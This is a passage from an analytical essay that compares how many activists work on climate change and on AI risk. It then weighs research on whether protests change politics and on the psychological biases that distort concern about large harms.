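The Antalya march was also modest by the climate movement's standards. Organisers counted about 7.6 million people worldwide in one week of climate strikes in September 2019. The movement has far more organisations too. Asianet Newsable's *Climate Activists Take COP31 Debate Into Antalya Streets With Demands for Justice* reports that more than 130 were due to attend the alternative summit that the march opened, already more than the researcher listed for AI. Climate Action Network, an international coalition of campaign groups, has about 1,900 members.

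The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that in 2023 foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to efforts to cut emissions. There is no equally careful figure for AI, but if each of the 1,100 FTEs costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the field costs $220 million a year. The UN says that renewable energy employed 16.2 million people in 2023.

| What one counts | Climate change | AI | Ratio |
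|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers at one event, November 2026 | 7,000 (police) | 1,000 (TASS) | 7 to 1 |
| Specialists who signed a letter | 11,000 scientists, 2019 | 1,324 company employees, 2026 | 8 to 1 |
| Organisations | 1,900 | 113 still active | 17 to 1 |
| Money per year | $9.3 billion or more | $220 million (a guess) | 42 to 1 or more |
| Largest mobilisation | 7.6 million in a week, worldwide | 1,000 in a day, London | 7,600 to 1 |
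| Paid jobs | 16.2 million | 1,100 | 15,000 to 1 |

Climate change is ahead in every row, so Chatonsky was right that it has more people. But the ratio in the last row is about 2,000 times the ratio in the first, so a campaigner could choose the ratio that suits their argument.

The last row is the least useful for a complaint about activists, because most people who install solar panels do it for a living. An online commenter on the count of AI safety staff also objected that installing panels is not a research job. A fair comparison would have to include everyone whose ordinary work makes AI safer, such as engineers who secure company networks. The row for mobilisations is also unfair, because it compares a week of worldwide protests with a single march.

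The first two rows probably make the AI movement look larger than it is. Miller says London has consistently had bigger AI protests than any other city, while Antalya was holding a summit that many campaigners could not afford to reach. The letters also differed, since the scientists declared a climate emergency and the AI employees asked for the option to slow down.

### Why some risks attract more activists than others

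Even a perfect count of activists would measure how much effort people are making, which may have little to do with how much effort a risk needs. One marcher in London in November wanted governments to ban superintelligence as they had banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Hardly anyone marches about the ozone layer today, because that ban worked. A low count can therefore mean that a cause has nearly succeeded or that nobody has started working on it.

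The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to campaign for something that would benefit all their members. Anyone who stays at home still benefits if the campaign wins. Suppose a safety law would be worth £10,000 to each of a million people, and one more marcher raises its chance of passing by one in a million. Someone who spends an afternoon marching gains a penny on average. A company that would lose £10 million from the law gains £100,000 on average if its lobbying cuts the law's chance of passing by one percentage point.

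Miller hopes to recruit 10,000 dedicated volunteers to lobby in this way. He quotes an American politician who got calls for five weeks from people whose jobs depended on sugar. They were easy to organise because each of them had a lot to lose. Extinction would kill everyone, but it threatens no particular group more than the rest. Mancur Olson's theory implies that an illustrator who is losing work to AI is more likely to join than someone with a general fear of superintelligence, and Transformer reported that illustrators were at the February march.

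Olson's theory does not easily explain the climate strikes. Millions of people marched even though none of them could expect their own marching to change the climate. Many people presumably march because they think it is right or because their friends are going, and a theory of personal gain does not predict how many will march for those reasons.

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that grievances alone do not explain the size of movements, because most societies always have enough discontented people to fill one. In their view, movements grow when they get money, staff and organisations, and their leaders can even help create a grievance. Miller's experience supports this. He says attendance has always been strongly correlated with how much work he put into organising a protest. Attendance dropped in February 2025, when he was busy, even though AI had not become safer.

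The San Francisco protests also fit this pattern. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that two dozen people came in September, shortly after OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. If turnout followed the evidence of danger, one would expect more people than in July. But the protest was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, so the turnout is weak evidence that the public was unmoved.

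The climate movement also draws larger crowds partly because it has had much longer to build an organisation. PauseAI started only in 2023. The marchers in Antalya included trade unionists and campaigners on food, forests, gender equality and peace, and each of those groups could bring its own members. A climate organiser can therefore gather a crowd by asking the leaders of a hundred groups, while an AI organiser still has to persuade many people one at a time.

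Visible victims also raise the count of activists. Tendai Makanza, a Zimbabwean economist, could tell people in Antalya about the floods, droughts and hunger that African countries are suffering now. PauseAI's march in February also had speeches from people whom AI systems had affected, but nobody can describe having lived through human extinction. Future people can't march, which lowers the count for climate change as well, since most of the deaths in Bressler's projections come late in the century. This matters most for a danger that has not killed anyone yet.

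### When organisers aim for a high count

Movement leaders who aim for a high turnout can raise it without convincing anyone that the risk is more serious. Miller wants PauseAI to organise "the biggest protest possible" at all times. He has found that people sign up more readily for conferences, so he holds one at about the same time as a protest and invites the same people to both. Evans says speakers promised the crowd a hot meal after the march. Both are sensible campaign tactics, but they make turnout a less reliable measure of how concerned the marchers are.

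Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who has studied protests in Turkey, Egypt and the United States, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the size of a march may now be a poor guide to what a movement can do next. Before the internet, organisers had to spend months arranging buses, speakers and food to fill a city centre. Politicians who saw the crowd could infer that the movement was able to do other difficult things, such as winning elections. Today a few people can use social media to gather a similar crowd in days, without having built much of an organisation.

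In one of Miller's scenarios, this happens quickly after an AI disaster, when volunteers send a sign-up page round their networks and a million people march in Westminster. The march would show that people were frightened, but it would give little evidence of whether they would still be involved a month later, when ministers were negotiating the details of a treaty.

Marchers don't all want the same thing, either. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who joined the February march because they believed superintelligence would kill everyone. The protester was otherwise optimistic about AI and dismissed other marchers' complaints about water as "dumb". A count of 300 includes both this person and the people who came mainly about water, although they might take opposite sides on a law on data centres.

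### The people on the other side

A headcount of activists also leaves out people whose work increases the risk or blocks the activists' demands. For example, 1,000 activists facing 100 lobbyists would be in a very different position from 1,000 facing 10,000. Parmy Olson argues that AI companies put a tiny amount into safety roles compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. If the work on more powerful systems grows faster than the work on safety, the problem can get worse even as more people try to solve it.

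It isn't always possible to sort people into sides. The September protest in San Francisco, which had two dozen protesters, passed a software conference that had brought around 43,000 people to the city, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Few attendees had come to oppose the protesters, and most probably had no view on the matter. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* belong on both sides, since they want a way to slow AI down and are paid to develop it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the letter's backers "could just stop", since it is their company. That complaint applies better to Amodei than to a junior engineer, who could leave but could not stop the company.

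Counting climate activists presents the same difficulty. An engineer at an oil company may spend half the week on wind farms. A trade unionist may march for lower emissions and also campaign to keep a gas plant open. Subtracting opponents from supporters would give a more useful number than the headcount alone, but only if somebody could decide which side to count such people on.

### Whether many activists are evidence of danger

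Defenders of headcounts can reply that activists have reasons for what they do, so if a million people give up a day to march about a risk, perhaps they know something. In 1993 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled when this inference is sound. She assumed that each person has some private information about how bad things are, and that protesting takes time and can have worse consequences. Because people who think things are fine stay at home, others can learn from the turnout. In a later study she applied the idea to Leipzig in 1989, where weekly demonstrations grew until people could see how many ordinary East Germans had turned against their government.

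The model also implies that people should discount those who would march whatever the facts were. Suppose a city has 1,000 activists who attend every protest and 10,000 other residents, of whom 2% march if a danger is serious and 1% march if it is not. Total turnout is then 1,200 or 1,100. This difference is informative in principle, but it is too small to detect if crowd estimates are off by 20% or more. Without the activists, the crowd would be 200 or 100, and the difference would be easy to see.

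To interpret a count, one therefore needs to know whether more people came than expected and who the extra people were. Miller says that a large fraction of PauseAI's members had never campaigned before, which makes their presence more informative than that of someone who marches every month. But turnout is informative only if the marchers have information of their own. Every East German had such information from living under the government. An illustrator knows how AI has affected her income, and a farmer knows how the weather has affected his crops, but neither learns from this how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an ice sheet is to collapse.

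Employees of AI companies may well have such information, so a signature on *Pacing the Frontier* could count for more than a place on a march. But both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some critics also suspect the companies of using such letters to keep out competitors, in which case signing might even serve the employees' interests. On the other hand, 267 people withheld their names, probably because they thought being identified was risky.

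The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't work on frontier AI. If 3,000 people were in a position to judge, 1,324 signatures would show strong support, but if 30,000 were, then most of them disagreed, didn't care, or never saw the letter.

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how a crowd can grow without anyone in it having learned anything new, a process they called an availability cascade. A few people voice alarm about a danger, which brings it to mind for others, who then find it more plausible and repeat the alarm. Some people join in because they assume the rest must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also described campaigners who start such cascades deliberately.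 Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They argued that alarm about it in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of harm.

A cascade can also start around a real danger, so finding one does not show that people are wrong. Cascades can suppress concern too. If most people treat a risk as a joke, those who worry about it may say nothing, and a low headcount is then poor evidence that the risk is small.

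The value of each extra person depends on independence. Take a judge who is 60% reliable, meaning that he calls a risk serious 60% of the time when it is serious and 40% of the time when it isn't. When he says that the risk is serious, the odds that it really is go up by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If ten such judges reach the same conclusion independently, the factors multiply:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If instead one judge forms a view and a thousand people copy it, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Someone who first gave the risk a 10% chance of being serious (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that to about 87% after hearing the ten independent judges, but only to about 14% after hearing the thousand.

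Real activists fall somewhere in between. If ten of them formed their views from three independent sources, each as reliable as one of these judges, the factor is about 3.4. Treating a large crowd as independent can lead to absurd results. Suppose a thousand judges vote 520 to 480 that a risk is serious. The margin is 40 votes, so the formula multiplies the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. But a thousand independent judges who were each 60% reliable would have split about 600 to 400, so a vote as close as 520 to 480 is a sign that they are less reliable, or less independent, than the formula assumes.

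Most climate marchers trust scientists, many of them through the IPCC, on how much the planet will warm, so they resemble the thousand who copy one judge. But the scientists are a much better judge, and they rely on many separate records of temperature and ice. If an assessment would reach the right answer 99% of the time, its conclusion multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 99, whether seven thousand or seven million people march in support of it.

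## Estimating what more activists would achieve

Someone who knows how many people already march against a risk still has to work out what one more would add. An extra activist reduces harm only through a chain of effects. A slightly larger protest gets slightly more coverage, the coverage changes some people's minds, and those people vote differently or put pressure on a company. A government or company then adopts a new policy that makes the catastrophe less likely.

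Any of these steps can fail. Editors may ignore a march of 300 people, or report only the traffic jam it caused. Readers who agree with the marchers may still choose a candidate based on the cost of living. A company may break a promise when a rival pulls ahead, and a government may pass a law that nobody enforces or that addresses the wrong danger.

The steps' chances of success multiply, so if each of five steps works half of the time, all five work about 3% of the time. Raising the chance of any one step to 75% raises the overall chance to nearly 5%. A movement that gets plenty of coverage but has no workable policy to propose may therefore gain more from one person who can draft a law than from another hundred marchers.

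### Rain at the Tea Party rallies

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because places with big protests probably sympathised with the cause already. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by using the weather on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies across the United States. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people went. The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 drier ones, allowing for how often each county gets rain in April. The two groups had voted much alike in 2006 and 2008, so later differences between them probably came from the weather at the rallies.

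| Step | Effect of rain on the day of the rallies |
|---|---|
| Turnout | About half as many protesters |
| Local newspaper articles on the Tea Party that week | 20–25% fewer |
| People who strongly supported the Tea Party in October 2010 | About 6 percentage points fewer (the average was 12%) |
| People who voted Republican for the House in November 2010 | About 1% of the population fewer (the average was 15%) |
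| Votes cast by House members in 2010 | About one fewer conservative vote out of 24 |

Dividing the missing votes by the missing protesters gives about 12 Republican votes per protester, with a likely range of roughly 4 to 21. For the whole country, Madestam and colleagues estimate 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes, or about seven per protester.

They think the rallies worked by bringing people together. Counties where the day of the 2009 rallies was dry later had 13% more local organisers, and each extra protester that year meant about 0.8 more at the 2010 rallies, though some were presumably the same people returning. Lohmann's theory that a large turnout matters because it reveals what people privately believe can't be the whole explanation, because a dry day reveals nothing about anyone's beliefs, yet its effect on votes in Congress did not fade over the following year.

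The figure of 12 depends on the assumption that rain affected votes only by keeping people at home. Rain may also have made the rallies duller for those who came, or kept photographers away, as Madestam and colleagues acknowledge. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 other ways weather might affect results. The plausible side effects were often large enough to overturn published findings. Neighbouring places also get rain together and often share political trends, a problem raised in *Spurious Weather Effects*. In its simulations, standard tests found nonexistent effects in up to 99% of cases.

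Madestam and colleagues answer the second problem fairly well. They repeated their analysis with the rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none gave a cumulative effect as large as the real one. Mellon's objection is harder to answer, but it casts more doubt on the estimate of 12 than on the general finding, because rain on one afternoon in April 2009 could hardly have changed votes in November 2010 except by affecting the rallies or the coverage of them.

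Other movements should probably expect to achieve less than the Tea Party did. Its first big rallies came 18 months before a national election, and a major party was ready to take up its demands. The study also measures effects only as far as votes in Congress, so it can't show whether protests reduce harm.

### What politicians respond to

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested which features of a protest matter to politicians. They visited 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, and showed each one two of 32 versions of an invented television report about a march for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10 about how much the issue interested them, whether they agreed with the marchers, and whether they would act.

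| Change to the report | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 marchers instead of 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One shared demand instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| A calm march instead of broken windows and arrests | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| More protests planned instead of none | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

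The politicians' existing views mattered far more. On importance, the model predicts a score of 9.4 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 3.0 for the least sympathetic. If returns are logarithmic and a tenfold increase in marchers adds 0.35 points, each doubling adds only about 0.1. Even this estimate may be too high, because the reports also compared turnout with expectations, so some of the effect may have been surprise. Politicians also don't always act when they say they would.

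In the experiment's less united march, some people demanded a clearer asylum policy and others wanted peace in Syria. Nobody in Belgian politics opposed peace in Syria, yet adding that demand reduced the march's influence on politicians about as much as cutting turnout by nine-tenths. An organiser who builds a coalition by inviting people with other demands might therefore gain no influence over politicians, even if turnout rises tenfold.

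Leuschner (2024) gave 1,003 local politicians in Belgium randomly varied descriptions of protests. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* reports that peaceful protests got the most responsive reactions, while a large crowd mainly helped to get the issue onto a party's agenda. The two experiments gave different results on how much size matters, perhaps because local councillors and national politicians face different pressures.

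Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that real demonstrations had some effect on how much attention parliament and the government gave an issue, partly through the media. But attention is an early step, and a parliament can debate a problem for years without solving it.

### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan on a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or secede. Chenoweth noticed that none had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event.

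In 2020 Chenoweth published an update with two exceptions to the 3.5% rule, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Bahrain's uprising drew more than 6% of the population and still failed. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%.

Few campaigns have been that large, so a perfect record would not prove much. If 20 campaigns had passed the mark and the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be about 5%. Campaigns may also grow large partly because they are already likely to succeed. People are more willing to join when the army seems unlikely to shoot, and a government in that position may fall anyway.

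A campaign for a new policy differs from all of these. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them to stop. An elected government that ignores a march still has the obedience of its army and civil service, and can wait for the next election. Around a million people marched in London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion a month later. But about 20 million Americans, nearly 10% of the population, took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and that December Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act, which many politicians in both parties already supported.

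In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. The AI movement is far too small for that figure to help it choose between plausible plans. A climate treaty or a pause on AI also has to last for decades, which is a different task from removing a ruler once.

### Disruptive climate protest

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more confrontational methods than the rest. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a radical flank in Britain, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway round London. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the week of disruption. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%.

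The whole country heard about the motorway, so there was no control group, and other news could explain part of the rise. But two experiments by Simpson and colleagues (2022), with 2,772 participants, found the same pattern. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. However, people can support a charity without supporting the policy it wants.

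Violent protests seem to have a different effect from nonviolent ones. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. He estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% towards the Republicans. The second estimate uses rainfall, so Mellon's objection applies to it too.

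Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies of climate activism. They found strong evidence that it shifts public opinion and news coverage in the direction activists want, weaker evidence about votes, and very little about emissions, which cause the harm. Activism may have little effect on emissions, or the effect may be harder to measure. Researchers can survey public opinion in a week, but they can't observe what a decade of emissions would have been without the protests.

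### Whether to build a mass movement on AI

Until recently, most people who worried about losing control of AI tried to influence it from inside companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order, the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited researchers from leading companies. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

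Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, argues for more public pressure. Its report says social movements may suit AI well because the technology changes quickly and affects so many parts of life. Movements could push companies and politicians towards the caution that much of the public already wants. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, so her support for protest is not independent of that evidence.

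Her best example is Insulate Britain, which blocked main roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab found that the protests made home insulation a far more prominent issue, and says that moderate groups then won real changes in policy. We don't know what those groups would have won without the roadblocks, so it is hard to say how much the roadblocks contributed.

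Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement would do harm. He expects crude slogans to dominate it and lead it to push unworkable or mistaken policies, and he worries that politicians will associate careful organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". A former climate activist who now works on AI safety told Transformer something similar. For example, he said the two camps can't agree even on the facts about data centres' water use.

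If Leicht is right about the risk of bad proposals, an extra activist could be worth much less than the size of the danger suggests, or even make things worse. Suppose a movement has a 60% chance of pushing a policy that prevents 10 deaths and a 40% chance of pushing one that causes 10. On average, it prevents two deaths. Climate change provides a precedent, since some environmentalists have spent decades opposing nuclear power, which emits very little carbon.

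Rogers replies that many technical people underestimate what the public can understand. She thinks the climate movement can contain very different groups because they share the aim of limiting warming. Campaigners on AI, who include Hollywood writers, people living near data centres and researchers who fear extinction, have no such aim yet, but could perhaps agree on one if they met regularly. PauseAI US tries to solve this by welcoming anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their worry about AI. That should protect it from the penalty for mixed demands if marchers bring only banners about the pause.

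Both sides also worry about partisan division. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that climate change has become politically polarised in his country and that the AI movement must avoid this "at all costs". The Tea Party study complicates his position, because the rallies got results through one party, raising the Republican vote and having little effect on the Democratic one. A movement without a party may have no comparable way to turn marchers into votes, but one that joins a party can lose the support of half the legislature. Taking sides would probably hurt a campaign for an international pause more than a campaign for a tax cut, because ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

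A violent act could quickly damage the AI movement because the movement is so small. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly from someone in the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. When a movement has millions of members, most people have met one who would never make a threat, but few people have met an AI protester, so one threat could shape their view of all AI protesters.

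### The messages that recruit people

Even campaigners who want a mass movement disagree about whether to talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. People answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling.

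Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, but they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says they came last in every group. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down its average, as happened with mental health, where one line about an AI therapist did very poorly.

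People had to rank the messages, so the test can't show how many would act after reading even the best one. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer. Many felt it was up to them to retrain.

A small movement doesn't need the message that most people prefer. Miller's goal of 10,000 volunteers is about 0.015% of the British population. If one person in 5,000 would volunteer their evenings because of extinction and one in 20,000 because of jobs, extinction is the better recruiting message, even though jobs would easily win a survey of 1,063 people. Jobs might still be the better message for winning votes.

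Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a popular movement about AI safety alone would be a mistake. They want to start from harms people already recognise and use the public pressure to get broader rules. For example, public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that this anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. The movement would then have used its best opportunity to get a rule that does almost nothing to prevent loss of control of AI.

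### Where the next activist would do most

Nobody has measured what AI protests achieve. Madestam and colleagues could compare more than 500 rallies held on the same day, but AI campaigners have held only a few marches in a few cities, so researchers could learn very little from rain at one of them. Larger groups could learn more by experiment. PauseAI could choose at random which of 40 similar towns get a local group first, then compare how members of parliament speak and vote in towns with and without one.

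Until then, a newcomer has to rely on rough guesses. The value of one more activist is the change they make to the chance that a policy passes, multiplied by the deaths the policy would prevent. Suppose a climate bill is close to a vote and would prevent 10,000 deaths. Another 1,000 campaigners would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point, so each prevents 0.1 deaths on average. Suppose also that an AI treaty is nowhere near a vote but would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, preventing 8 million expected deaths. If another 1,000 campaigners raise its chance of passing by 0.01 percentage points, each prevents 0.8 deaths on average. If they raise it by only 0.001 points, each prevents 0.08, and the climate campaign is slightly better.

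No study could tell 0.01 points from 0.001, so the comparison depends on facts that a newcomer can check more easily. A campaign near a decision needs people where the undecided politicians are. A few hundred letters from a marginal seat might matter, while one more marcher in a safe seat may add nothing. A movement that is still too small benefits from new members mainly because early members recruit later ones, as they seem to have done at the first Tea Party rallies. That helps only if the movement is growing and the decision is far enough away. A person who expects governments to settle the rules for AI next year has less reason to build a movement that will be large in 2035. The British campaign against the slave trade, which Miller takes as a model, began in 1787 and took 20 years to win its first major law.

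Many people could do something more useful than march. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development, but those tools don't exist yet. Even if every government agreed tomorrow, somebody would still have to build them, so a researcher who can help would probably achieve more than a marcher. Officials have the most influence after politicians have accepted a principle and before anyone has written the details. But the next government can easily undo that work when few voters would object, as Biden's order shows.

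Donors matter most where organisers are short of money. Turnout at PauseAI's British protests depends heavily on how much time Miller has, so a high earner who dislikes crowds could add far more marchers by paying for another organiser than by attending. Activists would still face rich opponents, including a political fund, backed by AI investors, that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

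Employees have influence over their company that outsiders lack. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, after thousands of its staff had signed a letter against it and some had resigned. The same number of outsiders would probably have achieved less, because Google did not depend on their work.

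## Finding the errors that put concern out of proportion

If two disasters are equally likely and every life counts the same, one that would kill 8 billion people deserves a hundred times as much concern as one that would kill 80 million, but hardly anybody feels a hundred times as concerned. Psychologists have found several systematic errors in how people respond to large harms, and these can distort concern even when people have good estimates. Campaigners who think AI is neglected tend to cite the errors that make people care too little about huge death tolls, while sceptics prefer to cite the ones that make people care too much about strange and frightening dangers.

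### The price of 2,000 birds

Scope insensitivity is concern that barely rises when the number of people or things at stake rises greatly. In the best-known demonstration, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay for covers to stop migrating birds from landing and dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. On average, the first group offered about 4 cents a bird and the last group less than a twentieth of a cent.

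Shoppers may have pictured a single bird soaked in oil and answered according to how bad it made them feel, which hardly depends on the number of birds. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. A small cause may provide nearly as much satisfaction as a large one.

Economists have argued about these answers for more than thirty years, partly because governments can use such surveys to claim damages after an oil spill. Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own estimate of the damage, criticised the study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He pointed out that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population,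 so a shopper who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between them.

A few extreme answers can also hide a real trend. Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The averages, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson dropped the two highest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. But a hundredfold increase in birds still raised the average by only 64%. Carson concedes that the shopping-mall study is evidence of insensitivity, though he thinks careful survey design usually avoids the problem, and he lists more than 30 other tests.

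Those tests have not settled the matter. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) complained in a later review, *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, that most studies can show only whether people's answers change with the amount on offer, not whether they change enough. According to Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, the review passed little more than a third of the studies. He objects that it marked down researchers for honestly reporting several versions of their results, and he says that BP funded the reviewers' later criticism of the method. Whitehead himself worked for the state of Florida on the BP spill. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, say that the review misread their study.

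Whitehead suggests judging answers by their elasticity, the percentage by which payments rise when the quantity of the good on offer rises by 1%. In the bird study it was about 0.02. Nobody knows what it should have been, since people may reasonably care less about the 200,000th bird than about the first, particularly if the species is safe either way. This justification for a low elasticity is much weaker for human lives, because the last person to die in a catastrophe loses as much as the first.

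A campaigner who gives one evening a month to any risk that could kill "huge numbers" of people is making the same mistake as the shoppers in the bird study. The simplest correction is to compare the numbers for different risks side by side before deciding. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, notes in the foreword to its 2010 edition that each shopper saw only one number, whereas people in a real market can compare the options.

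### Saving lives in a small camp and a large one

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) think people respond to deaths much as they respond to light, where a candle makes a more visible difference in a dark room than in a bright one. They call this psychophysical numbing. Saving 1,000 lives seems a great achievement when it cuts a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000, but very little when it cuts one from 99,000 to 98,000.

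In one study, 162 students considered whether a small country should send a water-purifying plane to camps of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.5 in a camp of 11,000 people and 4.5 in a camp of 250,000. They chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in the small camp.

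The students marked down the large camp just as much when other countries were already meeting 93% of its needs as when hardly anybody there had clean water. There could be a sensible reason to prefer the small camp, such as a greater danger of reinfection in the large one, but that danger should have mattered more in the second case.

People may also spend so much on a single child trapped in a well because that child is the whole group at risk, so a rescuer can save everyone in it. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations for why people favor identified victims over statistical ones, and found that the most important was the high proportion of those at risk who can be saved. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic (2006) describes how people who would exert great effort for one victim become indifferent to the same victim as "one of many". Compassion can even fall as the number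 of victims rises, according to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*.

Numbing has a rough formula. In one experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, people's sense of a war's size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. By that rule, a disaster that killed 8 billion people would feel only about 4.4 times as bad as one that killed 80 million, even though it killed 100 times as many. Nobody has tested the rule on numbers that large. The rule may also differ between countries. Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, thinks people judge a death toll against the tolls they are used to hearing about, so a medium-sized disaster shocks people more in a country that rarely has one.

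Numbing makes small reductions in big risks look worthless. A law that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would save 8 million expected lives, yet many people would call it a failure. Many would say the same of a climate policy that prevented 100,000 out of 26 million deaths. The correction is to state the number of lives saved before the number at risk, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found helps a good deal. When 165 students read separately about three diseases, 65% said a treatment for a deadlier disease had to save more lives to deserve the same $10 million. When the students saw the three treatments together, with the lives each would save, most ranked the one that saved the most lives first. Only about 16% still ranked the treatments by the share of patients saved.

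### Small chances of something terrible

In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, an example of neglect of probability. The medians for avoiding a $20 loss were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds would justify. The researchers explained the difference by saying that people imagine a frightening outcome vividly and react to the image, which is equally bad at either probability.

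Another experiment by the same researchers failed to replicate. They had found that people were more likely to choose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 when the chance of getting either was 1% than when both were certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a far larger sample, and FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, records a small effect in the opposite direction. The shock experiment is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but this failure is a good reason not to rely heavily on it.

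Other evidence suggests that people handle small probabilities badly. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that people judged a chemical plant about equally risky whether the yearly chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. People began to tell the two risks apart when the researchers described in some detail car accidents that were about as likely.

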